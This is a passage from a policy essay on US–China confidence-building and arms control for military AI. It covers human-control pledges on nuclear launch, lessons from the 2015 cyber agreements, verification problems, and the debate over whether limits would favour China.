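The public statement is still useful. Shanahan points out that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising, and a shared statement gives each side some reason to doubt that the other is doing so. It also makes backtracking politically harder, because allies and domestic critics can quote it against a government that builds an automatic launch system. Officials can return to it later. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance the Trump administration would carry the agreement forward, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China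 Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees an echo of it in China's account of the September 2026 summit, which affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control".

These benefits are modest and depend on both governments wanting to keep the promise. Neither can inspect the other's command systems, so neither would probably notice if the other quietly gave software more authority. Lonergan regards the September 2026 arrangements as confidence-building measures, not arms control, and the Lima statement fits that description too. Sullivan likewise classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction when a reporter asked whether he was talking about arms control.

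Segal is not known to have commented on the Lima statement or on AI in nuclear command. However, his January 2026 remark about the Chinese military's wish for faster decisions is relevant to uses of AI that the statement permits.

### Bessent's account of a wider agreement

Two years after the Lima statement, Bessent described an agreement that would go much further. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it.

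His own descriptions don't match. He began with "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The broadest version would prohibit a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own, unless a sailor counts as involved for having switched it on. The narrowest would allow the gun and every other automatic weapon, as long as a person had approved the operation at the start. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who only watches a system choose its targets is arguably involved.

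No written statement records the agreement. The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It attributes this remark only to Xi and does not mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

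Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately. Leaders often say more in private than their officials will put in writing, and Xi's public remark is consistent with his account. But the evidence is one American official's summary on television, which he gave in three versions. After the Lima meeting, both governments published the same sentence within a day. The older pledge is much narrower but much better established, and it is still the only one US officials could quote back to China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the wider version in writing.

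## Which limits on military AI are realistic

Segal does not appear to have said publicly which limits on military AI he would support. The closest guide is his work on cyber agreements between the United States and China. Like military AI, cyber weapons are software that governments keep secret and that many states and private groups can build, so negotiators face some of the same problems.

### Segal on the cyber agreements

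The 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking came out of a September summit between Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, after more than a year of American pressure. The US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 American officials threatened sanctions. Beijing then sent a senior negotiator ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. The pledge did not limit spying for political or military purposes.

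A few months later, in a 2016 chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Segal and Tang Lan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, called the agreement "a significant symbolic step forward" and said that trust would depend on how the two governments carried it out. They had more doubts about another promise from the same summit, that neither country would be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The two sides might define such infrastructure differently, and neither could inspect the other's cyber operations or supervise its work on new malware. Segal and Tang still thought the promise might help establish shared norms.

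An earlier working group had stopped meeting after the 2014 indictments, when the two sides most needed it. They therefore urged both governments to keep meeting when relations were bad, rather than cancel talks to show displeasure. They pointed to talks about incidents at sea and in the air as a model, because these reduce miscalculation by making encounters more routine. Officials could do the same for cyberspace by clarifying their intentions, discussing what would justify the use of force and being more open about doctrine.

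At first the pledge on trade secrets seemed to work. In a 2016 blog post, Segal noted that security firms were seeing far fewer Chinese intrusions, though there were still "tons of skeptics". That winter, *How the Next U.S. President Can Contain China in Cyberspace* (Knake and Segal, 2016) still advised the next president to keep up the pressure. By September 2018 cybertheft was rising again, according to the introduction to Fawcett's (2018) interview with Segal, *U.S.-China Cyber Relations in the Trump Era*.

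The fullest account is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022). Segal directed the task force and wrote its report, but the conclusions are not simply his own, because the 25 members endorsed the general thrust, though not necessarily every finding. The security firm FireEye counted sixty network compromises by Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. The count starts more than two years before the pledge, so the indictments may explain part of the fall. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two hackers with ties to China's Ministry of State Security over intrusions at more than forty-five technology companies. The task force concluded that Washington's efforts with Beijing had "proved transitory".

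Segal does not apply this history to AI, but it suggests that limits on military AI would be harder to verify. Outsiders could judge whether China was keeping its word because the thefts happened on the victims' own networks, which security firms were monitoring. No American company would notice if China broke a promise about the software in its command centres.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

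The task force ruled out nuclear-style arms control in cyberspace, mainly because of the problem of verification. Negotiators cannot count flaws in computer code the way they could count missiles and bombers. States also develop cyber weapons faster and more secretly than nuclear ones, many more actors have them, and governments use them all the time. The task force separately warned that AI would increase strategic instability. It expected attackers and defenders to automate more of their work, which could have unintended consequences for operations that American leaders now control tightly.

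Two imaginary agreements show why military AI is hard to limit. The first allows two states a hundred missile launchers each. Launchers are large enough for satellites to photograph, and building one, basing it and training a crew takes time and leaves traces. An inspector who counts 101 launchers in one state has proof of a violation.

The second agreement bars armed drones from attacking without a person's approval. A drone that complies and one that doesn't can be the same aircraft with the same cameras, so an inspector has to read the code to confirm that it asks for approval. The air force could then update the whole fleet the next day with a version that doesn't ask. Lamberth and Scharre conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that inspections will remain a weak option until someone solves this problem.

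Lamberth and Scharre describe two possible solutions. Inspectors could install devices that alert them whenever the software changes, or manufacturers could fix the permitted code in hardware that nobody can rewrite. With the first, a routine update on the eve of a conflict would set off the alarm and might look like a breach. Any close inspection also shows a rival how a weapon works and perhaps how to defeat it. They suggest that software may one day be able to confirm what a program does without revealing its secrets.

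Negotiators can instead limit something visible. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, including those with conventional warheads, because nobody could easily tell from outside which ones were nuclear. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small killer drones could likewise ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. This approach also makes militaries give up weapons that nobody was worried about.

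The nuclear test ban followed a similar logic. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the number of on-site inspections under a comprehensive ban, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026). That summer, they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and allowed underground tests to continue.

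Civilian use makes AI even harder to limit. Sullivan points out that a fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, and international inspectors have long experience in policing it. The same AI model can speed up research and help to kill people. The spread of AI, which Segal stresses in his account of the AI contest, also increases the number of parties that would have to agree to any limits. Open-source equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months, respectively.

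### Measures from least to most demanding

Exchanging doctrine would require the least of both sides. Each military would explain which decisions it leaves to AI, who can approve an attack and how it tests its systems. CNAS (2026) suggests starting with American principles on military AI. Washington turned these into an international framework in 2023, and 54 other countries now support them. Each side would give up some secrecy. If one side gave a false account, its exercises or purchases might expose it, but the other side might also not find out for years. Even a true account may not convince a rival. In another chapter of the National Bureau of Asian Research volume, Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, and the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang wrote that American officials had briefed China on why US missile defences did not threaten its nuclear deterrent. Wu still listed those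 defences among China's concerns.

Incident notification, the task of the channel announced in September 2026, is harder because a government has to admit to its rival that something went wrong. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful. A government could cheat by staying silent, and its rival would know only if it detected the incident on its own. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so each side would still need its own intelligence.

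Rules for encounters between autonomous ships or aircraft are easier to check. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement inspired by the 1972 US–Soviet accord on preventing naval incidents. States would agree on how an uncrewed vessel behaves near other ships and how an armed one signals that it is about to use force, without having to reveal any code. Each navy would give up some freedom to crowd or harass the other, and its rival could record violations on radar and video. A software update could change a vessel's behaviour overnight, but the other navy would see the change at their next encounter. It might still be unclear whether a dangerous manoeuvre was ordered or caused by a malfunction, so the agreement would work best alongside a notification channel.

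Bans on particular uses have had more varied results. States have kept the ban on lasers designed to blind people, and Lamberth and Scharre attribute this partly to its focus on intended use rather than technical features such as power. Militaries also find it easier to renounce a weapon they do not yet rely on. For AI, the obvious candidate for a ban is its use in deciding to launch nuclear weapons. The human-control pledge already covers this and requires states to give up little, but there is little chance of detecting a violation.

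Segal's task force proposed a more demanding ban in the same area. It wanted the United States to negotiate limits with China and Russia on all cyber operations against nuclear command systems, including those in space. The limits would cover spying, because the victim cannot tell whether an intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack, and a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may launch first. The three powers would also separate their nuclear command systems from their conventional ones as far as possible. Under the ban, each would give up intelligence about its rivals' nuclear forces and a possible way to disable them in a war. A defender might discover an intruder but could easily miss one.

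The task force told policymakers to prepare for the negotiations to fail and to strengthen American systems whatever the outcome. Experts from both countries have done some of the groundwork in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), which assembled unclassified information so that Americans and Chinese could discuss these threats. The task force's proposal concerns hacking, not AI, but AI models that find software flaws quickly probably make it more urgent.

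Limits on capability demand the most. Lamberth and Scharre think computing power is the best thing to limit, because developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that states can track. Under an agreement, each rival would have to disclose where its chips are and what it trains on them, and probably admit inspectors to its data centres. Either could cheat by hiding chips or renting them abroad. Any fixed limit would also weaken with time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a developer needs only a sixteenth as much after three years. Trained models are also easy to copy and take far less computing power to run than to train. Both countries would give up commercial as well as military progress, and the United States would risk its lead.

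### Would arms control favour China?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject almost all of this. They argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because American law would force US companies to comply while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, and because China is behind in models and chips and so gains if everyone else slows down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear agreements, and they consider meaningful verification of AI almost impossible. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent.

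Their argument is strong against limits on capability, where a secret violation could give China a decisive advantage, but much weaker against the smaller measures. If China ignored the rules for uncrewed ships, the US Navy would notice and could stop following them too. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons would not slow down any American laboratory.

Lonergan defends confidence-building on these grounds. She writes that the proposed US–China dialogue and incident channel would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power between the two countries. Both governments want AI's military advantages, but both have reason to fear accidental escalation. In a 2021 position paper, China recognised that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan draws on American and Soviet Cold War experience, though she cautions that today's politics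 and technology differ.

Lamberth and Scharre defend selective limits. They think a ban is most likely to hold when a weapon seems horrible but not especially useful, which is why states have had more success banning chemical weapons than nuclear ones. This is discouraging for AI, since many militaries expect it to transform war. But an agreement doesn't depend on the other side's good character, because states mostly comply out of fear that the other side will retaliate with its own violations. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

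The threat works only if a state can detect cheating and is willing to act. Better inspections would not have helped in the Versailles case because, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves write, the other powers knew what Germany was doing and lacked the political will to stop it.

There is less disagreement about chips. Lamberth and Scharre also want to restrict China's production of advanced chips and keep its companies dependent on American technology. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the current controls leak, citing Chinese organisations that rent restricted chips through the cloud and an alleged smuggling scheme that ran through Singapore. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on crucial technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If they are right, restrictions can delay China, but Washington may later have to negotiate with it when they no longer work.

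Supporters and skeptics of an AI agreement can both cite the 2015 pledge. CNAS accepts that China's poor compliance calls for vigilance, but argues that diplomacy also lets Washington tell Beijing how it will respond to particular actions. The pledge also required little of the United States, which said it already did not steal secrets for its companies. In return, it got a few years of apparently reduced theft. An AI agreement with similar terms would be worth having even if it did not last, provided that the United States could tell when it had ended.

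### What governments have accepted

Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration on responsible military AI from an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The declaration was not binding, so fear of a one-sided legal obligation cannot fully explain their refusal. They may have objected more to the forum or the wording than to the principles, since the United States has promoted its own set of principles since 2023.

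After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts now have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

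So far, the United States and China have accepted talks, a channel for incidents and a general promise about nuclear weapons, none of which requires inspections. Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft look like the most realistic next step, because the two countries already have agreements on encounters between crewed ones. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests another option, agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons, which may have better prospects than agreements on either subject alone. That is a low standard, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor.

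Slow progress would not be unusual. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings among the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, and many of the resulting rules failed in the next war.
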